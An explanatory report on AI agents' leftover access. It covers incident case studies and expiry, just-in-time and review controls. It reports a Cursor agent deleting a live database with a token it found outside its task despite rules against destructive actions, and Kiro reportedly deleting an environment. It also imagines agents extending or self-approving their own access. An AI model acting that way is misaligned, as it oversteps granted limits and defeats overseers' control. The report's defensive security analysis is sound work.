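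Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder next took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems. These held settings that customers store for their applications, which can include keys and passwords for other systems. The intruder could read the settings that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and it closed the incident on 16 October, nearly six months after its first bulletin.

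Context AI points out that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant such broad permissions, while Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context AI and doesn't discuss the permissions in its bulletin. Both causes mattered, since the intruder needed a stolen token and the token was more useful because the employee had approved everything.

It is harder to tell whether the access had outlasted its purpose. The employee can't have signed up before June 2025, and the intruder took the tokens before Context AI closed the environment in March, so the grant was at most about nine months old at the time of the theft. Neither company says when the employee signed up or whether they still used the office suite. The grant had no purpose after the suite closed, but closing a product doesn't by itself cancel users' consents, because Google keeps the record of those. If the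 intruder used the token after the closure, the access had outlasted its purpose, but this is uncertain because neither statement gives the date of the token's first use.

A 90-day limit at Vercel on consents of this kind would have made the stolen token useless if the employee had signed up before about December 2025 and then stopped using the suite. An employee who used the suite every week would have renewed the consent, and Context AI would still have held a working token that could be stolen. Narrower permissions would have helped in either case, as would requiring an administrator to approve outside applications.

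A process for ending pilots would probably have missed this grant, because nobody had registered a pilot. Vercel published the application's identifier so that other companies could search for it in their own Google accounts. It warned that the wider compromise might affect hundreds of users at many organisations. It also told customers that deleting a project, or even their whole Vercel account, would not remove the risk, because the exposed keys might still give access to other systems.

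### A test application with access to real mailboxes

In the best-known older case, which did not involve an AI agent, Microsoft discovered an intruder in its corporate systems on 12 January 2024. The US and UK governments say the group responsible is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft*, a news report on the breach, the group gained access in November 2023 and reached a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate email accounts, including some belonging to senior leaders.

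Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) distinguishes two leftovers that summaries of this breach often merge: an old account in a test environment, which had no second factor, and an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The group got in through the account, and the application gave it the means to reach anything important. Someone who checked only whether the test account had administrator privileges could have missed the application's access.

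The group then created more applications and a new user account to approve their access. It used the test application to give the new applications a role that allows access to mailboxes. After that, removing the test application alone would not have ended the group's access. Microsoft warns that OAuth applications can let an intruder keep access even after losing the account they started with.

Microsoft calls both the account and the application "legacy" but doesn't say when or why they were created, or how long they were supposed to last. The access had probably outlasted its purpose, since an old test is unlikely to need elevated access to a live environment. After the breach, Microsoft advised other organisations to look especially closely at privileges held by identities that are unknown or no longer in use. It also recommended checking which applications can read mailboxes and removing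 that access where it isn't needed.

If the application's access had ended before November 2023, the attackers could not have used it to reach the mailboxes. A second authentication factor on the test account might also have stopped them, and Microsoft emphasises this fix. It says that if the same team set up the test environment today, mandatory policies would ensure that the account had one. An end date might have prevented this breach, but an intelligence service would presumably have looked for another way in.

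### A former customer and four forgotten credentials

The clearest case of access outlasting its purpose comes from a much larger theft involving Drift, a chat application that companies connect to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* calls Drift an AI chat application, though it may not choose its own actions as an agent would. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August.

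SpyCloud, which sells protection against identity theft, was one of the affected companies. It was no longer a customer of Drift or its owner, Salesloft, but a Drift token still worked in its Salesforce system. According to SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident*, the company cut off the token as soon as it learned of the possible theft. It believes the intruder reached ordinary records about its business customers but no data from its own products.

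SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a Drift customer. If that was before August, as its wording suggests, ending the access with the contract would have prevented its loss entirely. That rule wouldn't have protected Drift's current customers, who still needed their tokens when the intruder used them.

Many of the affected companies removed the access by hand only after the intruder had copied their data. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an undated collection of company statements, reports that Workday learned of the theft and disconnected Drift on 23 August, and that Avalara did so on 27 August. The companies acted quickly once they knew, but both dates fall after the ten days in which Google observed the copying.

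In October 2023, an intruder stole thousands of Cloudflare's credentials in a break-in at Okta. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company missed one token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them. The token belonged to a connection with Moveworks, which TechTarget identifies as an AI startup. One of the service accounts had administrator access to Jira, which Cloudflare uses to track bugs.

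The mistaken belief that a credential was unused is a strange reason to leave it alone, because unused credentials are the safest to delete. About sixteen months later, Cloudflare made the opposite mistake and caused a storage outage by deleting a credential that was still in use. A reliable record of when each credential was last used would have helped both times.

The intruder started probing Cloudflare's systems on 14 November and soon used the administrator access to create what looked like an ordinary employee's account. Prince and colleagues say the intruder did this to keep access if Cloudflare removed the service account. On 23 November, the security team received an alert and deactivated the service account 35 minutes later. Specialists searching the logs took another 48 minutes to find and deactivate the account the intruder had created.

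The intruder opened 202 of Cloudflare's roughly 194,000 internal wiki pages and copied 76 source code repositories onto a server it had access to. Cloudflare found no effect on customers' data or systems, but it still replaced more than 5,000 credentials, and the clean-up was its highest technical priority for over a month. Replacing the four missed credentials in October would have taken far less work.

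These connections were apparently still in use, so an end date on the grants would have been inappropriate, but expiring credentials would have worked. The intruder first probed Cloudflare 27 days after the break-in at Okta, and credentials that expired every two weeks would have been useless by then.

### A token for domain names deletes a database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. As PocketOS's founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, and did so with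 a Railway token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. He helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back.

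Nobody had granted this access to the agent. Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names for PocketOS's services, and says he didn't know it could delete anything. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it could reach a key to the live system, so the environment wasn't isolated. Crane says that Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules both prohibited destructive actions. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

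Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token effectively has full power. Abdelwahab replies that this token covered the whole account, the broadest level available, and that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, some of which can be limited to one environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

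Abdelwahab and Crane may be talking about different kinds of limits. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict *where* the holder can act, while Crane wanted to restrict *what* it can do. This is roughly the difference between an administrator role restricted to one office and the Helpdesk Administrator role. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database, but it could not have changed domain names on the live service. A token limited to the live environment could have, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify whether it would also have allowed the deletion. If so, PocketOS needed a token that could only change domain names.

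The token's lifespan might have mattered too. If it had expired the day after each change to a domain name, the token the agent found in that file would most likely have been useless. But Crane doesn't give the token's age, and PocketOS may have needed it regularly. An end date on the agent's own access, such as the end of a Cursor trial, wouldn't have affected a token issued for another purpose.

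Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but requests from other software took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests and to backups. The change does not limit how much access a token gives or how long that access lasts. With the delay, the agent could still have made the same mistake with the same token, but Crane could have reversed it on Friday afternoon.

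### Amazon's outage and the Kiro agent

Press reports link another coding agent, Amazon's Kiro, to a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Stack reports Amazon's explanation that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", but also cites a senior employee who told the *Financial Times* that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without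 intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

These accounts can be reconciled, because the role determined how much damage was possible and the agent, if the newspaper is right, chose the damaging step. According to The Decoder, Amazon told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Any tool or person with that role could have deleted the environment, but a fixed script would have done so only if someone had written that instruction.

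Even the number of outages is in dispute. The *Financial Times* counted at least two, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Fortune (2026) later covered a separate dispute about incidents at Amazon. Internal documents had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. It said its systems had allowed a user's error to have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon denies that AI was to blame, but it has twice accepted that a mistake could do more damage than it should have.

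An end date would probably not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, because the engineer was using the role for current work. It might have helped if the unexpected permissions were left over from an earlier task, which Amazon's statements don't rule out. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

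### What public incidents leave out

A company that finds a forgotten key and sees no sign of misuse will usually delete it and tell nobody. Public cases are therefore a biased sample, useful for showing how leftover access causes harm but not how often. Arrakis, an agent security company, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. Help Net Security reports that about 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days, and 44% hadn't run for 180. Around a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the organisation by an unsigned web request. The article doesn't connect any of these agents to a break-in, and many may never cause harm.

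Many harmful incidents also stay private. In 1Password's survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies, 33% of the developers who use agents said their company had had a breach or security incident tied to software identities with too many privileges, according to Help Net Security. Some of these developers may work at the same company, and the identities may not belong to agents. Still, few of these incidents can have led to a public account as detailed as Cloudflare's.

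The sample also can't show whether leftover access is more dangerous than access in current use. If an intruder steals one credential at random from a company with 900 grants in use and 100 leftovers, there is a 90% chance that it belongs to a grant in use, even though each leftover is just as risky. Among the six cases here, only SpyCloud's access had clearly outlived its purpose, and Microsoft's probably had. That may be because leftovers are rarer than access in use, or because companies are less willing to admit to them.

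Companies with reputations to protect wrote most of these accounts. The accounts explain the break-in or mistake in much more detail than the original decision to grant access, so the first question has no firm answer in any of the six cases.

| Case | Did anyone mean the access to be temporary? | Did it outlast its purpose? | Would an end date have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel and Context AI | Not recorded | Not recorded; yes if the intruder first used the token after the office suite closed | Only if the consent had expired before the theft and the employee hadn't renewed it |
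| Microsoft's test application | Not recorded | Probably | Probably, for this route into the mailboxes |
| SpyCloud and Drift | Not recorded | Yes, SpyCloud was a former customer | Yes, if the access had ended with the contract |
| Cloudflare's four credentials | Not recorded | Apparently not, since the connections were still in use | Yes, if the credentials themselves had expired within 27 days of the theft |
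| PocketOS and Cursor | Not recorded | Not recorded | Only if the token had expired before that Friday; a token limited to domain names would have worked on any day |
| AWS Cost Explorer and Kiro | Not recorded | Not recorded | Probably not; a narrower role would have been more likely to help |

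## Controls that make access expire

Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice". Cloud and identity companies offer five mechanisms that end different parts of the access. No single end date would remove all of the help-desk agent's access on day 42. If the role expires, the API key still works, and if the company replaces the key with one-hour tokens, the role stays in force. None of the five mechanisms detects the end of the trial, so a person has to estimate the date in advance or end the access when the decision about the trial is made.

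### A role assignment with an end date

The most direct control is an end date on the role assignment. An administrator chooses the account, the role, and when the assignment starts and ends, and the directory removes the role when the assignment ends. Microsoft emails the role's holder and the administrators when the assignment is within 14 days of expiring, and again the day before. Nobody is likely to read email sent to an agent's service account, so the administrators' copy matters more.

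Microsoft offers access packages for agents with their own agent identity. A package bundles group memberships, application permissions and directory roles, and it can end on a set date. As the date approaches, Microsoft notifies the agent's sponsor, who can request an extension if the company's policy permits it. Unlike in the original trial, the agent loses the access if the sponsor does nothing.

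A company can prevent an administrator in a hurry from making a permanent assignment, which an optional expiry date would not do. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, a policy for roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can forbid permanent assignments and set a maximum duration. This requires a particular licence.

An expiry control ends the agent's administrator role, but it does not remove the agent's key, the IT manager's consent or any accounts the agent created. An open session may also keep the role's powers until the application checks permissions again.

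### A date condition in the access policy

In some cloud services, a company can attach a condition to an entry in its access policy, and the entry then gives access only while the condition is true. Google Cloud's *Configure temporary access* shows how to do this with one line. If the help-desk trial began on Monday 5 October 2026, the line for the end of day 42 would be:

```
request.time < timestamp("2026-11-16T00:00:00Z")
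```

A cloud service can enforce an expiry date in an access policy by comparing it with the time of each request. A "Z" at the end of the timestamp means UTC, so access that expires at 00:00Z on a Monday ends at seven on Sunday evening in New York during winter. In AWS, a condition called `DateLessThan` sets the expiry, and a second condition can set the start.

The service checks a date condition at every request, so the grant ends when the condition expires, even in sessions that are already open. The agent can still use the key to authenticate as the account and use any other access the account has. The condition limits only its own entry, so if another entry gives the account the same role without a date, the agent keeps the role.

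Conditions can also limit access to certain hours. Google's sample condition for weekdays from nine to five allows 45 hours a week, not 40, because its last permitted hour runs until 17:59. That schedule wouldn't suit an agent that resets passwords at night. Conditions can restrict what an agent does as well. Google Cloud's *Generosity Under Conditions* uses them to limit a service account to two named tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software.

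### Short-lived tokens in place of a stored key

Anyone who copies the API key from the help-desk agent's configuration can use it. A company can avoid storing a key if the platform that runs the agent can prove which program is running. The platform gives the agent's program a signed statement of its identity. The program presents the statement to a token service, which checks the signature, looks up which role the program may use and issues a token. The program repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

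Surapani and colleagues recommend separating proof of identity from authority to act. The token service should issue authority only after checking the user, the policy and the requested action. Otherwise the platform's proof of identity becomes a universal secret, as powerful as the key it replaced. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends tokens that last 15 to 60 minutes and carry only the permissions for one task.

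A token's lifetime matters most when someone revokes the access and a service checks only the token's expiry time. If the administrator removes the agent's role at noon, a 60-minute token issued at 11:59 still works until 12:59. If the agent renews its token every hour and the revocation comes at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average.

| Token lifetime | Longest use after revocation | Average | Tokens per day |
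|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 96 |
| 60 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 24 |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 2 |

Even seven minutes is a long time for software that can send thousands of requests in seconds. A service that changes passwords should check the caller's role on every request, whatever the token's lifetime.

Short-lived tokens expire on their own, and the session ends if the software can't get a new one. The grant of administrator access stays in place, so a running agent can keep renewing its token. Short-lived tokens are safer than a stored key once someone shuts the agent down, because no key remains for anyone to find and use years later.

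Short-lived tokens may still depend on a stored secret. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that in Microsoft's system the blueprint, the template for a group of agents, holds the credential for all of them. If that credential is a stored secret, anyone who copies it can obtain new tokens for every agent made from the blueprint. Microsoft also accepts federated credentials, which rely on proof from another identity system instead of a stored secret.

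### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access is meant for powers that an agent needs only occasionally. Suppose an agent has to change group memberships for about five minutes a week. In the system that Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes, an administrator first creates an entitlement. It lists who may request access, which roles they can get, the maximum duration and, optionally, who must approve. Each use then follows the same sequence:

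1. The agent requests a role for a certain time and gives a reason if the entitlement demands one.
2. An approver accepts or refuses. If nobody answers within 24 hours, the request lapses.
3. Google adds the role to the access policy, with a date condition.
4. Google removes the role when the time is up, or the agent gives it up sooner.
5. The audit log records the request, the decision and the grant.

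Google deletes its list entry for a grant 30 days after the grant ends, but the audit log can keep the record longer. An investigator who looks only at the list could conclude that an agent never had the role.

An agent that needs a role for five minutes a week but holds it all week uses it 0.05% of the time. If it instead activates the role for one hour a week, it holds it 0.6% of the time, which is still twelve times longer than necessary.

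Cutting the time an agent's administrator role is active probably cuts the risk by a smaller proportion. Someone who steals the agent's credential at a random moment will usually find the role inactive, but may be able to request it or wait for the next activation. Shorter activations do little to prevent the agent's own mistakes, which happen while it is working and the role is active. Limiting what the role allows is more useful for preventing those mistakes.

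Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration that combines both kinds of limit. An analyst signed in with a second factor and asked an agent to investigate a server. Okta's software issued a token naming both the analyst and the agent, then a short-lived certificate for the server. It also created a local account on the server and removed it when the session ended. The analyst's browser reached the server in 37 seconds. In testing, the agent's model eventually accepted a request to analyze a restricted part of the server's memory, but the server's policy blocked the attempt. This is one demonstration by a company that sells the product, but it shows that a person's approval needn't take days.

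Agents can't use every just-in-time system. In Microsoft's cloud, a role assignment can be active, which works immediately, or eligible, which the holder must activate first. Microsoft doesn't allow eligible assignments for applications or service principals because those identities can't perform the activation steps, which may include a second authentication factor. An agent with an agent identity can instead request an access package through software.

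When just-in-time access expires, the agent remains eligible to request it again. Microsoft's *Assign a role to a group using Privileged Identity Management* says this eligibility is permanent by default, though an administrator can set an end date. An agent from an abandoned pilot could therefore have no active role but still be able to request one years later. The company should set the eligibility to expire on day 42 too.

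When an activation ends, Microsoft removes the role within seconds, but an application that has stored the result of an earlier role check may continue to allow access. If a service checks the role only when it issues a 60-minute token, and the agent gets a token in the last minute of a one-hour activation, the access lasts nearly two hours.

### Revocation that also ends sessions

If the company decides in week four to stop the trial, two weeks before the planned dates, it needs to revoke the access and end the agent's open sessions. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that companies still need to be able to do this when tokens expire automatically.

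The AWS command that revokes a role's sessions identifies them by when AWS issued each token. AWS points out that requests signed with a long-term key have no issue time, so the command doesn't affect them. An administrator could revoke every session, and a copied long-term key would still work.

According to AWS, the command also applies to everyone using the role. If the agent and the nightly script share a role, ending the agent's session also ends the script's, which is another practical reason to give the agent its own identity.

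Administrators can make a temporary AWS credential useless by removing its permissions, even if the credential stays valid until it expires. AWS's instructions are therefore compatible in practice, although its pages seem to disagree about whether temporary credentials can be revoked. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says they can't be, while AWS elsewhere says they can, but that the administrator must also change the permissions behind them.

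The administrator should remove the role and the IT manager's consent, disable the key, and then end the sessions. If she ends the sessions first, the agent's software can open a new one a minute later. Accounts and files that the agent created will remain after these steps.

Revocation needs a trigger, and the decision to end the pilot is an obvious one. Surapani and colleagues also list a changed prompt or model, the removal of a tool, a leaked credential and abnormal patterns of use. A company can set some of these to shut the agent down automatically. Microsoft recommends practising the shutdown, and doing so in the first week would show whether the agent keeps any access afterwards. When an outside supplier has temporary access to an AWS account, either the person who initiated the request or an administrator can end that access early, according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation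 access*.

### Accounts and keys that outlast the grant

Derived access, such as the scanner account the agent created in the original trial, can survive all five mechanisms. The company can limit what the agent can create, and it can search for what the agent has created.

A permission ceiling sets the most an identity can do, whatever roles people give it later. AWS calls this a permissions boundary, and an identity can generally do only what both its own policies and the boundary allow. If a role allows an agent to reset passwords, manage groups and appoint administrators, but the boundary includes only the first two, the agent can't appoint administrators. AWS says the limit holds even if someone modifies the agent's policies.

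To cover derived access, the company must let the agent create only roles that carry the same boundary, and must prevent it from changing or removing that boundary. A boundary doesn't normally have an end date, but it is a policy, so the company can add a date condition to it. In principle, the agent's role and every role it created would then lose their permissions on the same day, including any roles the company had forgotten.

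Microsoft limits the permissions that an agent identity can be given, as well as the roles. For example, it blocks full control over user accounts. Compass Security tested these limits by trying to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 resources to an agent identity. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944.

Most of the 944 allowed permissions may be harmless, but Compass Security classifies six as dangerous. For example, Microsoft blocks the permission to manage all applications but allows a similar one to update them, which is enough to add new credentials. Another lets its holder assign directory roles. Compass Security also found no restrictions on roles in Microsoft's cloud service, where an agent could become an owner of resources. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an agent identity can't hold administrator privileges.

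When a pilot ends, deleting its agent identity isn't enough if the identity's blueprint remains. A blueprint can always create new agent identities in the directory, even if no administrator has visibly consented to that. Anyone with the blueprint's credential can therefore create another agent, which may inherit permissions. Inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity's own entry, so an inventory has to check the blueprint as well.

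To find derived access, the administrator starts with every identity the agent has used and searches the log for accounts, keys, roles and consents that those identities created or changed. She repeats the search for each account or key she finds until nothing new turns up. In the original trial, she would find the scanner account and its key in the first round, and in the second she would see whether that account had created anything.

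The log has to go back to the first day of the pilot. If the directory keeps entries for 30 days and the reviewer searches on day 42, the entries from about the first twelve days are gone. That search would miss a scanner account created on day 9, which a weekly search would have found. Because the agent shares a service account with the nightly script that creates accounts for new employees, the reviewer would also have to separate the script's entries from the agent's by hand.

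No log search can find every copy of a key, so if the agent wrote a key into an email or a file, the safe course is to replace the key. Password resets need the same care, even if the agent's role is narrow, because the agent has access to every password it sets. The directory should therefore force the user to choose a new password when they first sign in after a reset.

### The help-desk agent, rebuilt

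If the help-desk company uses Entra ID, it can't simply give a new agent identity the narrow role that fits the agent's job. Microsoft's list of roles that agent identities may hold excludes Helpdesk Administrator and Password Administrator, as well as Global Administrator.

The company could leave every reset to its staff, but then it wouldn't learn whether the agent gets employees back to work faster. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to read requests under an agent identity, while its software resets passwords through a new service account that nothing else uses. Microsoft likewise recommends separate roles or tools for reading and for making changes. Microsoft's limit on agents' privileges doesn't apply to the service account, so the company has to prevent anyone from giving that account a broader role.

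| Part of the access | Original trial | Rebuilt trial | After day 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting passwords | The broadest administrator role, with no end date | Helpdesk Administrator role on the agent's own service account | The role has expired |
| Proving identity | An API key in the configuration | 15-minute tokens, issued after the platform proves which program is running | The software can get tokens until someone stops it, but they carry no role |
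| Reading the mailbox | The IT manager's consent | An access package, with the IT manager as sponsor | The package has expired |
| Reading company files | The IT manager's consent | A policy entry for the help-desk guides, with a date condition | The condition is false |
| Changing groups | Part of the broad role | The agent drafts the change, and an administrator activates a role for herself to make it | The agent never had the power |
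| Open sessions | Nothing ends them | A scheduled job ends them just after midnight | At most, a 15-minute token still works in a service that doesn't check again |

The just-in-time role goes to a human administrator because Microsoft's limits make it awkward to assign one to the agent. She can read the proposed change before activating the role, so activation also serves as an approval.

If an agent's administrator access is set to expire on day 42 and the company stops the trial on day 28, forgotten access lasts another 14 days instead of indefinitely. If the company adopts the agent, the IT manager has to request an extension before day 42. Someone can then check whether the role is still appropriate, though the administrator could approve the extension without checking.

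The agent identity and the service account remain as records after the access expires. Microsoft recommends putting time limits on roles, tokens and approvals while keeping an agent's identity stable, which makes its history easier to follow. The company should still disable the accounts, so that nobody can give them a role by mistake.

### When the work outlasts the access

Expiry can interrupt a job partway through. Suppose an agent needs three hours to move 400 employees into new groups, but its role lasts one hour. It stops after about 133 employees, and the other 267 or so may lose access to something they need.

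Microsoft's two warning emails give administrators time to extend a role when the grant lasts weeks. For a one-hour activation, Google notifies the requester when the grant ends, which is too late to extend access for a running job. The agent's software therefore has to compare the remaining time with the remaining work before it starts each batch. Google also lets requesters schedule access up to seven days ahead, so someone can reserve three hours for a job that needs them.

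A reduced fallback role limits the confusion when a job stops partway. With read-only access, the agent can still report which 133 employees it has moved, but it can't finish or reverse the job without the permission it has lost. For changes that are harmful when half complete, the company should split the work into steps that are safe on their own or have a person ready to renew the access.

Other software can also make expiry fail. Google's just-in-time system adds and removes entries in the access policy, and Google Cloud warns that it may not work as expected if anything else modifies them. Terraform, a widely used tool that configures cloud services from files, can overwrite a temporary entry that isn't in its files. The agent would then lose its role in the middle of a task, before its access was due to expire.

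Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud and Okta's guides to these mechanisms give no figures for how many incidents expiry has prevented or outages it has caused. Santos-Grueiro's experiment comes closest to testing this. Withdrawing access didn't reduce the number of tasks that coding agents completed, but those were controlled tasks, not a company's daily work. The argument for expiry therefore rests on how the mechanisms work and on individual cases such as SpyCloud's leftover token. This is a good argument for expiring the access of an agent that nobody uses any more, but it's unclear whether frequent expiry prevents more harm than it causes when an agent has to work overnight.

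### When people renew without thinking

A company with 50 agents, four grants per agent and monthly expiry has to handle 2,400 renewals a year, or about ten every working day. People who see that many will start to approve them without checking them, and someone may write a script to do it. Microsoft's rules allow this, because an administrator can extend a role on her own initiative without anyone's approval, and Microsoft notifies the other administrators only afterwards.

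Requiring a person to renew access has some value even if they do it carelessly. If everyone has forgotten the help-desk agent, nobody will click "extend" and its access will end. Automatic renewal by a script removes this benefit, so a company that allows such scripts might as well make the access openly permanent.

If an agent is still in use, a named person should renew its access, give a reason and set a new end date. One weakness of giving this job to the agent's sponsor is that sponsors usually want the agent to keep working and suffer little of the harm from a breach. When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft transfers the role to the sponsor's manager, who may know nothing about the agent. The manager can learn what the agent does by letting its access expire and waiting for complaints, but this is risky.

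Requiring fewer renewals would probably help more than making each one stricter. A six-week pilot needs one six-week grant, with shorter limits only for its more dangerous permissions. If the company in the example moved from monthly to quarterly expiry, its 2,400 renewals would fall to 800, about three a day. But a forgotten grant could then last up to three months.

### When approvers stop reading

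An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, lists password resets among the actions for which an agent should need human approval. ISACA is concerned about malicious instructions hidden in support tickets, which is a sound reason. But at 20 requests a day, the help-desk agent would ask for 600 approvals in a trial of 30 working days. Nearly all would be for people like Maria, and an approver who has seen 300 harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

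Google Cloud lets administrators require up to two levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each. Extra approvers help less than one might expect. Suppose each approver independently reads one request in ten and always recognises a fraudulent request when reading it.

| Approvers | Chance that at least one reads a given request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

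The real figures would be lower if each approver assumed that someone else had read the request. One person who reads every request would do better than all ten, but this is realistic only if requests are rare. For the help-desk agent, the company could approve routine resets with a fixed rule and ask a person only about unusual ones, such as a new password for the finance director. If unusual requests came twice a week, the approver would see 12 requests during the trial instead of 600.

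The rule could miss a fraudulent reset for an ordinary employee, so the company would be accepting some risk in order to focus attention where the damage would be greatest. In the arrangement Okta describes, the agent doesn't get the privilege until someone approves. This is safe for the company, but an employee locked out at night before an early flight would have to wait.

### When an agent extends its own access

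Letting an agent request access isn't a problem in itself, because each request is recorded and someone else can refuse it. Google's system lets service accounts and agent identities elevate their own access, but approval is optional. If it isn't required, no one can refuse, and an agent could hold a role all week by making 168 one-hour requests in a row. The log would show every request, but someone would have to review it.

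Microsoft and Google differ on whether an agent may approve requests. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* says that approvers can't approve their own requests and that service principals can't approve any. Google lets administrators name service accounts and agent identities as approvers. It suggests having them check requests against a ticketing system so that staff don't have to.

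If the help-desk agent can create tickets and the approving agent looks only for a matching ticket, the help-desk agent can supply the evidence for its own request. It might do this without malice, for example by creating a ticket because its last request to get an employee into the payroll system failed without one. An automatic approver should rely only on records that the requesting agent can't write, and a person should decide any extension beyond the planned end of the pilot.

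A rule against approving one's own requests compares accounts, so it doesn't work if the agent can also use the approver's account. If the IT manager is signed in on the computer where the agent runs, the agent could request an extension through its own service account and might then be able to open the approval page and click "approve" as him. The log would show a request from one account and an approval from another, just as if he had approved it himself.

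## Reviews, audits and the decision at the end of a pilot

An end date stops the help-desk agent's access on day 42, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should have any access after that. A company may also have older grants with no end date. In an access review, someone periodically checks these grants and confirms or removes each one. An audit tests whether the organisation can show who allowed which access and what the agent did with it.

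An access grant can pass a review and fail an audit, or the reverse. If the company adopts the agent and gives it a narrow role that it uses every night, but nobody records who approved this, the role should pass the review but not the audit. If the head of security instead signs a form that gives the agent the broadest role, and the log records everything the agent does with it, an auditor may find nothing missing, but a reviewer should still remove the role.

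### An access review, step by step

Suppose the company reviews access every quarter, and the first review after the original trial comes seven weeks after day 42:

1. The administrator exports every grant from the directory, along with the keys and consents that a list of roles leaves out.
2. She adds each grant's owner, purpose, end date and last use.
3. Each owner receives the lines they are answerable for and chooses to keep, reduce or remove the access.
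4. Someone makes the changes.
5. Someone else checks that the removed access no longer works.

In the original trial, the export lists the agent's role under the nightly script's account, so the reviewer has no reason to suspect that the role belongs to a finished experiment.

A review can also fail after the reviewer has made the right choice. If clicking "remove" only opens a ticket, the role stays until someone deals with the ticket. The company must decide in advance what happens if an owner doesn't answer. If access continues by default, the review won't catch grants whose owners have left.

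The Missouri Office of Administration tells state agencies to look for inactive, idle and orphaned accounts and to check how much access each user has. It allows an agency's own systems staff, its internal auditors or outside auditors to do the review. Systems staff know the most about the accounts, but at the help-desk company, the administrator would then be reviewing access that she herself granted.

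### Why reviewers approve what they don't understand

Reviewers lack the context that SC Media finds missing from these lists, and they also have little time. A manager with an hour to check 200 lines has 18 seconds for each. That may be enough to recognise an employee's name, but not to find out what a service account does. Approving a line leaves access as it is, while removing one might stop new employees from logging in.

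People who approve an agent's requests all day may stop reading them, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Quarterly reviews are less frequent, but a long list of similar entries could easily have the same effect.

Reviewers would probably do better with a question that states what the agent did and what else it can do: "The agent reset 540 passwords during the trial. It can also appoint administrators, which it never did. Should it keep that power?" The IT manager could answer that, but he may not have the technical knowledge to answer "Does this account still need the administrator role?"

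A company could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding fictional grants that any attentive reviewer would remove. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most of the grants they approve may be justified. Suppose the company adds ten fictional grants and the reviewers remove three, along with six real grants that were no longer needed. If they caught both kinds at the same 30% rate, the list had about 20 unneeded real grants, and about 14 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only ten test grants, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

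If each quarterly review has a 30% chance of catching a leftover grant, the grant has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of surviving a year of reviews. On average it would last eight and a half months, with six weeks until the first review and another seven months until a review catches it. These figures assume that earlier approvals don't affect later reviews. In practice, a reviewer who sees that a colleague approved the grant last quarter may be even more likely to approve it.

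### Comparing permissions with use

A company can make reviews easier by comparing the permissions an agent has with those it used over a given period, then proposing to remove the unused ones. AWS has a tool that automates much of this by reading the log of an agent's activity and generating a policy with only the access that appears there. AWS recommends checking every quarter for permissions that agents no longer need.

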